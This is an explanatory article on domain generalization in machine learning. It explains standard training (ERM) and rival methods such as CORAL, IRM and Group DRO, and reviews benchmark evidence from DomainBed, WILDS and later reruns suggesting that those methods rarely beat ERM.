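# Evidence that domain generalization methods rarely beat standard training

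## What is domain generalization, and what is it compared with?

Domain generalization is the problem of training a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it also predicts well on data from a source not used in training. For example, a tumour detector trained on tissue slides from a few hospitals should also work in other hospitals. Ecologists train animal classifiers on photographs from existing camera traps (motion-triggered cameras left in the wild) and then use them on photographs from new cameras, where the background, the light and the mix of species differ. Accuracy often falls on the new source, and researchers have published dozens of training algorithms meant to prevent this. The usual baseline for these algorithms is standard training, which ignores where each example came from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested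 a range of the algorithms under equal conditions and found that carefully tuned standard training performed about as well as the others.

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera or one drawing style. The source domains are those on which a model trains, and the target domain is the one on which researchers test it. Each source domain $d$ supplies labelled examples $(x, y)$ from a distribution $P_d$. The target domain has a distribution $P_T$ that differs from all of these, and the goal is a predictor $f$ with the smallest expected loss there:

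$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_T}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is. All domains share the same kind of input and the same set of labels, as *Domain-invariant Feature Exploration for Domain Generalization* (2022) states. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) gives an example from PACS, a dataset of 9,991 images in four styles, in which a model might learn seven kinds of object from paintings, cartoons and sketches and then have to recognise them in photographs.

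The goal depends on $P_T$, but the training data include no samples from it. Every method must therefore assume that something stays the same between the source domains and the target, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that nobody can test such an assumption beforehand. Several source domains help because a pattern that holds in all of them has held across at least some change. Methods for a single source domain also exist, but *Domain Generalization* (2021), another survey, notes that most research assumes more than one.

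### Standard training and the template of its rivals

Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It pools the examples of all source domains, $n$ in total, and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat f_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

If future examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, the average loss on a large training set is a reasonable guide to the loss in use, but this reasoning does not apply to a new domain. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) also argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that pooling and shuffling data from different sources destroys the evidence of which patterns vary from source to source.

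Most rivals keep the average loss and add a term to it. Writing $R_d(f)$ for the average loss in source domain $d$, and $K$ for the number of source domains, the common template is

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{d=1}^{K} R_d(f) + \lambda\,\Omega(f)$$

The penalty $\Omega$ grows when the source domains differ in some respect that the method's designers think should be constant, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favors reducing that difference over fitting the training data. At $\lambda = 0$ only the average loss remains, so a penalty method with an ideally chosen $\lambda$ could hardly do worse than ERM. But $\lambda$ has to be chosen without data from the target domain.

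The template also changes the baseline slightly, because the sum above counts each domain equally while pooled ERM gives large domains more influence. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) note that their penalty methods sampled equally from each domain and so gave small domains extra weight. A gain over pooled ERM can therefore come entirely from the weighting rather than the penalty.

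### The main families of methods

Many methods match feature distributions. A neural network first turns an input into a list of numbers, its features, and then classifies on the basis of those features. If the features look alike in every source domain, the hope is that they will look alike in the target too, and that the classifier will carry over. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares the mean of the features in each domain, $\mu_d$, and their covariance matrix, $C_d$, which records how each pair of features varies together. Up to scaling constants its penalty is

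$$\Omega_{\mathrm{CORAL}} = \sum_{i<j} \Big( \lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert^2 + \lVert C_i - C_j \rVert_F^2 \Big)$$

where $i$ and $j$ run over pairs of source domains and the second term is the sum of squared differences between matrix entries. At each training step a small batch from each domain passes through the network, the algorithm computes the means and covariances, and the update moves the features so as to lower both the classification loss and the mismatch. The original version, in *Deep CORAL* (2016), had the covariance term alone. Other methods in the family replace the two statistics with a second network. Domain-adversarial training, for instance, trains that network to identify the domain from the features while the main network learns features that make the identification fail.

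A known weakness of matching is that it can penalize useful features. If one camera photographs far more deer than another, good features for recognising deer should be distributed differently at the two cameras, and a penalty on that difference discourages the network from using them. Arjovsky and colleagues raised this objection and proposed invariant risk minimization, which looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every source domain. Suppose green pasture lies behind 80% of the cows in one country's photographs and 90% in another's. Pasture then predicts "cow" at different rates in the two domains and fails this requirement, but the shape of a cow could meet it however many cows each country has.

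Group DRO, for group distributionally robust optimization, has no penalty and changes the weights on the domains instead. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define it by a min-max objective over groups $g$ of training examples:

$$\min_f \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

Here $\hat P_g$ is the training data of group $g$. The inner maximum finds the group with the highest average loss, and the outer minimum lowers that loss. This protects against every mixture of the groups, because no mixture can have a higher average loss than the worst group. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step, it multiplies each weight by an exponential of the group's current loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the model on the weighted loss, so groups with higher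 loss gain weight. The algorithm needs group labels only for training, not for prediction.

Sagawa and colleagues designed the method for groups that are rare in the training data. In their Waterbirds dataset, only 56 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird against a land background. In domain generalization, each source domain becomes a group, so if the domains are hospitals, the method concentrates on whichever training hospital has the highest loss. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) cautions that if one group has many wrong labels, those labels keep its loss high, and the model may end up fitting the errors.

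Meta-learning methods simulate the move to a new domain during training. MLDG, an early example, holds out some of the source domains at each step, takes a trial update to reduce the loss on the others, and then measures the loss on the held-out domains. The real update lowers both losses, which favours changes that also help on domains not used to compute the trial update.

The last large family alters the data. Inter-domain Mixup takes two examples from different domains and trains on a blend of them, with a random $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

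$$\tilde x = \alpha x_i + (1-\alpha)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \alpha y_i + (1-\alpha)y_j$$

Simpler augmentation crops images at random, shifts their colours or turns some of them grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as removing features, since a model trained on the same object in many colours relies less on colour. They used the same augmentation for every algorithm, including ERM, on their natural-image datasets. "Standard training" in such comparisons means training with the plain objective, which can include a large pretrained network and strong augmentation.

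### Neighbouring problems and the data they allow

Published results often mix domain generalization with three related problems. What separates them is the data that a method may use.

| Setting | Labelled training data | Unlabelled data from the test distribution | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalization | Source domains only | None | Average accuracy on the target domain |
| Subpopulation shift | Every group that appears at test, in different proportions | None | Accuracy on the worst group |
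| Domain adaptation | Source domains | A large pool, during training | Accuracy on that target domain |
| Test-time adaptation | Source domains | A small amount, after training | Accuracy on the target domain |

Koh and colleagues put domain generalization and subpopulation shift into one framework by treating the training and test distributions as mixtures of domains. In domain generalization the two mixtures share no domains, while in subpopulation shift every test domain also occurs in training, but in a different proportion. If a model does badly on a minority group, its developers can therefore give that group's training examples more weight, but a hospital that contributed no slides has no examples to reweight. Some real tasks combine the two problems. One satellite-image task in WILDS tests on images from later years than the training images and also requires good accuracy in every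 region, including regions with few training images.

Domain adaptation assumes that many unlabelled examples from the target are available during training, and that there are resources to train a separate model for each target. In test-time adaptation, a trained model adjusts itself where it is in use, with a modest number of unlabelled examples and usually without the original training set. Koh and colleagues regard the difference as one of degree, but it matters a good deal to someone with hundreds of cameras, who would need to train a model for each one under domain adaptation.

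The same algorithm can be used in several settings, and good results in one may not carry over to another. *Deep CORAL* introduced the covariance penalty for domain adaptation, where it compares labelled source data with unlabelled target data. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) still uses it that way, and *Test-time Correlation Alignment* (2025) applies it to test-time adaptation. In domain generalization, CORAL can only compare source domains with one another. If the domains are hospitals, aligning data from two known hospitals is a weaker basis for predictions about a third than aligning their data with data from the third.

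### A worked example: Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built a small dataset in which the failure of standard training follows from arithmetic. They started from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and made three changes:

1. Digits 0 to 4 receive the label 0, and digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. A random 25% of the labels flip, so that the shape of the digit agrees with the final label 75% of the time.
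3. Each image becomes red or green according to its final label, with exceptions at a rate that depends on the domain. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one source domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the target domain.

When the source domains are the same size, colour agrees with the label in (80 + 90) / 2 = 85% of the pooled training data. A rule that uses only colour is wrong on 15% of examples, while one that uses only shape is wrong on 25%, so the colour rule has the lower average loss.

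A network can use both cues, but its best prediction still follows colour in every case. Colour is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25% of the pooled examples, and shape is right and colour wrong in 0.75 × 0.15 = 11.25%. The cues therefore disagree in 32.5% of the examples, and colour is right in about 65% of those. Shape affects only how confident the prediction should be. The table below gives each rule's expected accuracy and expected cross-entropy loss when the rule states the correct probabilities for the pooled training data. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss for classifiers. Lower is better, and a coin toss scores 0.69.

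| Rule | Source accuracy | Source loss | Target accuracy | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 85% | 0.42 | 10% | 1.72 |
| Shape only | 75% | 0.56 | 75% | 0.56 |
| Both cues | 85% | 0.35 | 10% | 1.38 |

ERM selects the last row, which has the lowest source loss. That rule is 10 points more accurate than shape in the source domains but 65 points less accurate in the target. Real networks show much the same pattern. In the experiments of Arjovsky and colleagues, ERM reached 87.4% on the source domains and 17.1% on the target. The source accuracy is above 85%, the most that could be expected from any rule on fresh data, so the network had probably memorized some of the random label flips. The same network trained on grey images scored 73.0% on the target.

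The source data show that colour is a less stable cue than shape, since colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both. Not every method uses this difference. Under any weighting of the two source domains by Group DRO, colour is still right between 80% and 90% of the time and so predicts the label better than shape. CORAL does not help either if the network relies on colour alone. The two labels are about equally common, so about half the images are red in every domain, and the mean and variance of the colour feature barely change. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by accuracy on held-out source data, accuracy on the reversed domain was 10.0% for both ERM and Group DRO and 10.1% for CORAL.

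Ignoring colour is also not the best choice for every target domain. Shape predicts the label better than colour only where colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time, which isn't the case in either source domain. In a third domain with 85% agreement, a model that relied on colour would be ten percentage points more accurate than one that relied on shape. The reason to prefer shape is the belief that the correlation between colour and label, which already differs between the source domains, may change much more in a new one.

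The choice of target also matters when reading published scores. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use each of the three domains as the target in turn. When the reversed domain is among the sources, colour agrees with the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled data, so relying on colour would do little to reduce ERM's training error. Its accuracy on the hidden domain is then 72.7% or 73.2%. Averaging these with the 10.0% for the reversed domain gives ERM's reported Colored MNIST score of 52.0%. This mean of two near-ideal results and one almost complete failure looks like the result of guessing on a two-label task.

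## What did the DomainBed comparison find?

Colored MNIST is one of seven image datasets in DomainBed, the open-source testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built for their comparison. Papers on domain generalization used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings, so a higher score in one paper might have had nothing to do with its algorithm. DomainBed tests every algorithm under the same conditions. The version of the study published at the ICLR conference in 2021 covers fourteen algorithms and 58,000 trained models. The Colored MNIST scores above come from an earlier version with nine algorithms, whose figures differ slightly from those below.

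### Algorithms, datasets and procedure

DomainBed compares thirteen algorithms with ERM. Six belong to the families described earlier: CORAL, domain-adversarial training (DANN), invariant risk minimization (IRM), Group DRO, MLDG and inter-domain Mixup. MMD matches feature distributions as CORAL does, but uses a different distance measure, and CDANN is a form of DANN that matches features separately for each label. VREx approximates IRM by penalizing the variance of the average loss across source domains. MTL and ARM give the classifier a summary of each example's domain. SagNet randomizes image style so that the network relies on content, and RSC discards the most active features during training so that the network has to use others.

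| Dataset | Images | Domains | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 70,000 | 3 degrees of agreement between colour and label | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 70,000 | 6 angles of rotation, from 0 to 75 degrees | 10 |
| PACS | 9,991 | Art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 7 |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 4 collections of photographs | 5 |
| OfficeHome | 15,588 | Art, clipart, product pictures, photos | 65 |
| TerraIncognita | 24,788 | 4 camera-trap locations | 10 |
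| DomainNet | 586,575 | 6 styles, from quick drawings to photos | 345 |

Each of the 31 domains takes its turn as the target. For every algorithm and every target, the procedure has five steps:

1. Split each domain at random into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%).
2. Draw 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight, and train a model with each on the large parts of the source domains.
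3. Pick one of the 20 with a selection criterion, using the small parts.
4. Measure the accuracy of the chosen model on the large part of the target domain.
5. Do all of this three times, with new splits, new hyperparameters and new initial weights, and report the mean and its standard error.

Because of the last step, the error bars include variation from the hyperparameter search, a source of variation that papers in the field often leave out. Twenty draws seem to be enough. On PACS, under training-domain validation, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ERM's accuracy was 85.5% with 20 draws and 85.2% with 100.

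The DomainBed study used three criteria to select models. Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the source domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains extra models, each without one of the source domains, and picks the settings that perform best on the omitted domains. Oracle selection uses labelled data from the target domain, so it isn't a fair benchmark, and the study limits it to evaluating each model once, at the end of training.

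On five of the datasets, every algorithm starts from ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network already trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and trains it further with the same augmentation. On the two MNIST datasets, the algorithms train a small network without augmentation.

### The averages

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the seven datasets.

| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Oracle selection |
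|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| SagNet | 67.2 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
| Mixup | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.7 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| **ERM** | **66.6** | **63.2** | **68.7** |
| MTL | 66.2 | 63.5 | 68.5 |
| DANN | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
| ARM | 66.1 | 62.2 | 68.1 |
| RSC | 66.1 | 62.7 | 68.2 |
| CDANN | 65.6 | 62.2 | 68.2 |
| VREx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
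| MMD | 63.3 | 60.7 | 66.9 |

Of the thirteen methods compared with ERM under training-domain validation, four finish above it, by 0.1 to 0.9 points, and nine finish below. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that no improvement over ERM is statistically significant in a t-test at the 5% level, but with three repetitions such a test can miss a small real gain. Their finding is also unlikely to hold for each dataset separately. On OfficeHome, CORAL scores 68.7% and ERM 66.5%, each with a standard error of 0.3, so the gap is about five times its own standard error. But thirteen methods and seven datasets give 91 such comparisons, so a few large gaps will occur by chance.

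The methods at the bottom of the table rank low mostly because of their results on DomainNet. ERM reaches 40.9% accuracy there, compared with 33.9% for IRM, 33.6% for VREx, 33.3% for Group DRO and 23.4% for MMD. Without DomainNet, IRM's average would be about 0.3 points below ERM's instead of 1.2.

One reason for the many near-ties is that the search can pick a penalty weight close to zero, which makes a competing method behave almost like ERM. But the search can also miss such weights. It draws IRM's penalty weight from a range of 0.1 to 100,000, so only some of the 20 draws come close to ERM.

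### Does no rival win by more than one point?

The study's best-known claim is that no method beats ERM's average by more than one point under any selection criterion. The printed results contain an exception, since CORAL averages 65.0% under leave-one-domain-out validation, 1.8 points above ERM's 63.2%. No other method beats ERM by more than one point under any criterion.

Much of CORAL's larger lead comes from two noisy results. With one TerraIncognita location as the target, CORAL reaches 52.4% (standard error 7.2) and ERM 34.4% (standard error 5.6). On one of the Colored MNIST domains, CORAL reaches 59.5% (standard error 8.2) and ERM 50.1%. These two of the 31 targets contribute about 1.1 points of the 1.8-point lead.

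The one-point limit also depends on which datasets are averaged. Under training-domain validation, ERM and CORAL tie on both MNIST datasets, which narrows the gap between their averages. On the other five, CORAL leads by an average of 1.3 points. It also has the highest average under all three criteria, but this is weaker evidence than three separate experiments because the criteria are applied to the same search. CORAL may have a small advantage on these datasets, and none of the thirteen methods appears to have a large one. The authors advised practitioners to use either ERM or CORAL.

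### A published gain that disappeared

When the DomainBed study appeared, RSC had the highest published accuracy on PACS, 87.8%, using the same ResNet-50 network as DomainBed. In the rerun, RSC scored 85.2%, with a standard error of 0.9, and ERM scored 85.5%.

| Target domain in PACS | RSC as published | RSC in DomainBed | ERM in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 87.9 | 85.4 | 84.7 |
| Cartoons | 82.2 | 79.7 | 80.8 |
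| Photos | 97.9 | 97.6 | 97.2 |
| Sketches | 83.4 | 78.2 | 79.3 |
| Average | 87.8 | 85.2 | 85.5 |

The loss is largest on sketches, at 5.2 points, and almost zero on photographs. The rerun does not show what caused the difference. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that many papers do not describe how they chose their hyperparameters, so some may have used the test data, which could produce a gap this large. With 100 draws and oracle selection, plain ERM reached 88.0% on PACS, slightly above the published RSC figure. But RSC reached only 86.2% with oracle selection and 20 draws, and differences in implementation could also explain part of the gap.

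The study also compares its ERM results with the best earlier published result on each of four datasets. The published results average 81.6%, and DomainBed's ERM averages 81.9%. ERM is ahead on Rotated MNIST, VLCS and OfficeHome and behind on PACS. This is weaker evidence than the reruns because the setups differ. Some of the earlier papers used ResNet-18, a smaller network. On Rotated MNIST, DomainBed divides all 70,000 digits among the six angles, while earlier work rotated the same 1,000 digits to make every domain.

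### What the averages leave out

Scores in the main table are averaged over test domains and then over datasets, which hides ERM's failure on the reversed domain of Colored MNIST. Under training-domain validation, all fourteen algorithms fail there, scoring between 9.8% and 10.5%. ARM has the best Colored MNIST average, 56.2% against 51.5% for ERM, but its whole advantage comes from the other two domains. It scores 82.0% on one of them, and because shape alone is right only 75% of the time, it must be using colour to score that high. Its accuracy on the reversed domain is 10.2%, so its higher average doesn't show that it copes better with a misleading colour cue.

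Averages can also hide a success. With oracle selection, IRM reaches 58.5% on the reversed domain, 29.8 points above ERM's 28.7%, on the type of problem for which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed it. The reversed domain is one of three in its dataset, and the dataset is one of seven, so this gain adds only 1.4 points to the overall average. IRM still finishes 1.8 points below ERM in the oracle column, mainly because of DomainNet. Its better models were already among the 20 candidates, but selecting by accuracy on source data did not find them.

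*DGSAM* (2025) reports the standard deviation of accuracy across test domains alongside the DomainBed average. Accuracy can vary widely between domains. On PACS, ERM scores 97.2% on photographs and 79.3% on sketches, so its average of 85.5% is a poor predictor of its accuracy on any particular style.

### The effect of the network

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also trained ERM with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and with and without augmentation. They report that the larger network adds 3.7 points and augmentation adds 0.5.

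| ERM variant | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no augmentation | 75.8 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 35.0 | 35.8 |
| ResNet-18, augmentation | 75.8 | 79.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 |
| ResNet-50, no augmentation | 78.6 | 83.2 | 67.7 | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| ResNet-50, augmentation | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 |

The figure of 3.7 points understates the effect of switching to ResNet-50. It matches an average over all seven datasets, including the two MNIST datasets, which use another network that doesn't change. On the five datasets in the table, ResNet-50 adds about 5 points, roughly four times CORAL's lead over ERM on those datasets.

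The mean effect of augmentation is small, but it varies by dataset. Augmentation raises accuracy by almost 5 points on TerraIncognita, where light and background vary from camera to camera, and lowers it by about 1 point on OfficeHome. The pretrained networks had also seen augmented images during their ImageNet training, so this experiment cannot show how much augmentation would help a network that had not.

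### What the study does not claim

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that nobody can prove a general claim such as "algorithm X does not outperform ERM", because it specifies no experimental setting. Their evidence covers their own implementations, search ranges and datasets, and they leave readers to judge how relevant that setting is. They also allow that a stronger implementation of a rival algorithm might beat ERM.

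ERM could score about as well as the other methods and still not solve the problem, since nobody knows what accuracy a perfect method could reach. The authors ask whether ERM is as good as possible on these datasets or "simply as poor as every other alternative". They also doubt that the tasks are realistic, because anyone who wants to classify cartoons would do better to collect and label a few cartoons. The study covers only image classification.

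### Reruns in 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers have compared old and new methods on the DomainBed datasets. The broadest comparison is in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (Chen and Seghouane, 2026), which covers ERM and twelve earlier methods, all trained with ResNet-50 on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. ERM averaged 68.7%. Only two of the twelve did better, CDANN with 68.9% and RDM, a method from 2024, with 69.4%. CORAL and SagNet, the leaders of the original table, averaged 66.9% and 67.2%. Most of CORAL's deficit comes from TerraIncognita, where it scored 41.6% and ERM scored 49.0%.

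This rerun used fixed training settings instead of searching for settings for each method, which may have disadvantaged some competing methods. Chen and Seghouane's two proposed networks reached 69.5% and 69.2% after a search over their architectural settings. Chen and Seghouane call their improvements "relatively modest in some settings".

VREx can match ERM, but it needs tuning to do so, and an untuned comparison would make it look much worse than it is. In DomainBed, where both methods had a hyperparameter search of 20 draws, they scored within 0.3 points of each other on both OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that averaged over three hyperparameter settings instead of selecting the best. In that experiment, ERM scored 65.8% on OfficeHome and VREx scored 57.6%. On TerraIncognita,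 ERM scored 46.2% and VREx 40.5%.

In *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (October 2026), Gupta and Sethi tested an algorithm that divides each source domain's features by the square root of a learned positive number during training and adds several penalties. They compared six variants, including ERM, on the same four datasets as Chen and Seghouane, with every domain as target and four random seeds, for a total of 384 runs. The full method averaged 1.61 points below ERM and trailed it on every dataset, by 0.77 points on VLCS and up to 2.96 on TerraIncognita.

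The difference is not statistically significant in their main test (p = 0.125, or 0.250 after correction for two comparisons), and with only four datasets it could not have been. The test calculates how often randomly assigning signs to the four dataset differences would produce an average at least as extreme as the observed one. Even if every difference has the same sign, two of the 16 possible sign combinations, all positive and all negative, are at least that extreme, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/16 = 0.125. A method that scored 20 points below ERM on every dataset would have received the same p-value. A secondary calculation, which assumes roughly normal differences, gives a 95% interval from 3.17 to 0.04 points below ERM.

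It is also doubtful that feature scaling caused the deficit. One variant kept the method's training procedure but fixed the scales and switched off all the penalties, and it still scored 1.7 points below ERM. The procedure handles the source domains separately and updates the network's normalization statistics six times per step, while ERM updates them once. Gupta and Sethi also found faults in the code. One penalty was zero in every run, and the scale cancelled out of another. Their result is evidence against this implementation, but the geometric idea behind it remains untested.

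Some recent papers do report larger gains, and for these the baseline needs a close look. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 86.4% for SAGM, one of the newer methods, and 83.8% for ERM, a lead of 2.6 points. Against the 85.5% that ERM reached in DomainBed, the lead would be 0.9. ERM's accuracy varies this much from one paper to the next:

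| Source of the ERM result | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 |
| Chen and Seghouane | 84.1 | 67.1 | 49.0 |
| Gupta and Sethi | 85.9 | 70.2 | 47.1 |
| *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* | 83.8 | 66.6 | 47.2 |

The spread is 2.1 points on PACS and 3.7 on OfficeHome, larger than most of the gains claimed for new methods. Differences in pretrained weights and training settings could explain it. Copying baseline figures from an older paper is therefore risky, because the new method and the methods it is compared with may differ in more than the algorithm. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) copies baseline figures from DomainBed's PACS results.

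A gain can also depend on how much of the network researchers train. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proposes a method that leads on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome when the pretrained network stays frozen, with average improvements of 2.1 to 4.2 points. When the whole network was trainable and photographs were the target, the method reached 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. The advantage may not vanish on cartoons or sketches, because this check used only one target, on which all methods do well.

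The clearest exception among the recent results comes from training with wrong labels. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) flips 25% of the PACS labels at random. ERM averages 76.7% in this setting, and most of the specialized methods beat it, with the paper's own method ahead by about 7 points. ERM++, which keeps ERM's objective but improves the training recipe, also beats ERM. CORAL still does worse than ERM on cartoons and sketches.

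## Does the finding hold on shifts met in real use?

Most of the DomainBed datasets contain artificial shifts, such as rotated digits or photographs in place of cartoons, so the result might not carry over to the shifts that deployed systems face. WILDS takes its ten datasets from applications such as tumour detection, wildlife monitoring and code completion. Koh and colleagues found that CORAL, IRM and Group DRO gave almost no benefit over ERM on nine of them. Other researchers have since run similar comparisons on tabular data, text, data that change over time, and sensor recordings.

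### How WILDS selects and measures its shifts

Koh and colleagues chose the datasets together with specialists in each field. They kept a dataset only if standard training did much worse under the shift and if the split between training and test data matched a real use. The training data also had to come from several labelled domains, so that a method had some basis for learning what varies. These choices leave a better method plenty of room to improve on ERM, but they also make WILDS unsuitable for estimating how often real shifts do harm. Koh and colleagues left out many splits of Amazon and Yelp reviews by time, user or product category because these caused only modest drops in performance.

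A drop in accuracy on new domains does not prove that the shift did the damage, because the new domains may simply be harder. Suppose a wheat detector trains on European fields and then meets North American ones where the plants stand closer together. Crowded wheat heads are difficult to tell apart even for a model trained on such fields. Write $A(P, Q)$ for the accuracy of a model trained on distribution $P$ and tested on $Q$, with $S$ for the source and $T$ for the target. The drop that most papers report then splits into two parts:

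$$A(S,S) - A(S,T) = \underbrace{A(T,T) - A(S,T)}_{\text{effect of the shift}} + \underbrace{A(S,S) - A(T,T)}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}$$

Koh and colleagues argue for measuring the effect of the shift alone by comparing a model trained on the original training set with one trained on target data, testing both on the target distribution. A fair comparison needs about as many labelled target examples as the original training set has, and that many are rarely available. On four datasets, they compromised by replacing part of the training set with target data to train the second model, then testing on the remaining target data. For iWildCam and Py150, they instead compared test results with results on held-out data from the training domains. Both datasets have hundreds or thousands of domains, divided at random between training and test, so the training and test domains should be about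 equally hard.

This kind of check ruled out one candidate dataset for the benchmark, a set of records of New York police stops. Models had to predict whether a stopped pedestrian carried a weapon, and they did much worse for some racial groups and locations. Training specifically on the groups with the worst results did not improve those results, so the shift could not explain why the models did worse on them.

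The table gives ERM's results, in percent except for PovertyMap, where the measure is a correlation.

| Dataset | Task | Test domains | Measure | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal species | New cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour tissue | New hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment of cells | New laboratory batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
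| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict laboratory results for molecules | New molecular structures | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Locate wheat heads | New countries | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Groups seen in training | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW | Classify land use | Later years | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | New countries | Lower of urban and rural correlation | 0.60 | 0.45 |
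| Amazon | Predict star ratings | New reviewers | Accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | Complete code | New repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The size of a drop depends on the measure. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each species and then averages over species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. ERM's accuracy on iWildCam falls only from 75.7% to 71.6%. This suggests that performance worsens mainly on rare species, although the share of empty photographs also differs between cameras and affects accuracy.

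On CivilComments and Amazon, the in-distribution figure is an average over everyone, while the figure it is compared with covers only the groups or users for whom the model does badly, so a gap can exist without any new domain. On Amazon, Koh and colleagues found similar accuracy for the worst-served users whether or not the model had trained on reviews by the same people. On FMoW, by contrast, the gap between regions (55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa) appears only when the test images also come from later years.

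### ERM against three alternatives

Koh and colleagues tuned the penalty weights of CORAL and IRM on a validation set from domains used in neither training nor testing. The scores below use the same measures as before. GlobalWheat has no entry for CORAL or IRM because neither adapts easily to locating objects. Its ERM score differs slightly from the one in the earlier comparison because the test sets differ slightly in size.

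| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
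| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Excluding CivilComments, the table has 25 comparisons between ERM and another method, and ERM does better in 24. In the other, CORAL leads by 1.8 points on iWildCam. Chance could explain that lead, because ERM was run only three times on iWildCam, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.3.

ERM's advantage is also larger than in DomainBed, where most methods finished within a point or two of each other. CORAL scores 9.3 points below ERM on the molecules, and IRM scores 21.7 points below it on the cell images. Some of this gap may come from the implementation. Koh and colleagues suspect that their estimate of IRM's penalty goes wrong on iWildCam because many cameras supply few photographs. Reusing ERM's best settings for everything except the penalty weight may also have lowered the other methods' accuracy on that dataset. Of the three methods, only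 IRM was originally designed for domain generalization. The table is therefore weak evidence about newer algorithms, but it shows that adding an established robustness method can lower accuracy substantially.

### Ten runs on Camelyon17

Camelyon17 contains about 450,000 small image patches from 50 lymph node slides, with ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation data and a fifth the test data. Koh and colleagues picked the test hospital because its patches looked most different from the rest. Half of the patches in each set contain tumour tissue, so guessing would score 50%. Koh and colleagues trained each algorithm ten times with the same settings and different random seeds. The table shows mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs for the test hospital.

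| Algorithm | Held-out patches, training hospitals | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2 | 84.9 | 70.3 (6.4) |
| CORAL | 95.4 | 86.2 | 59.5 (7.7) |
| IRM | 91.6 | 86.2 | 64.2 (8.1) |
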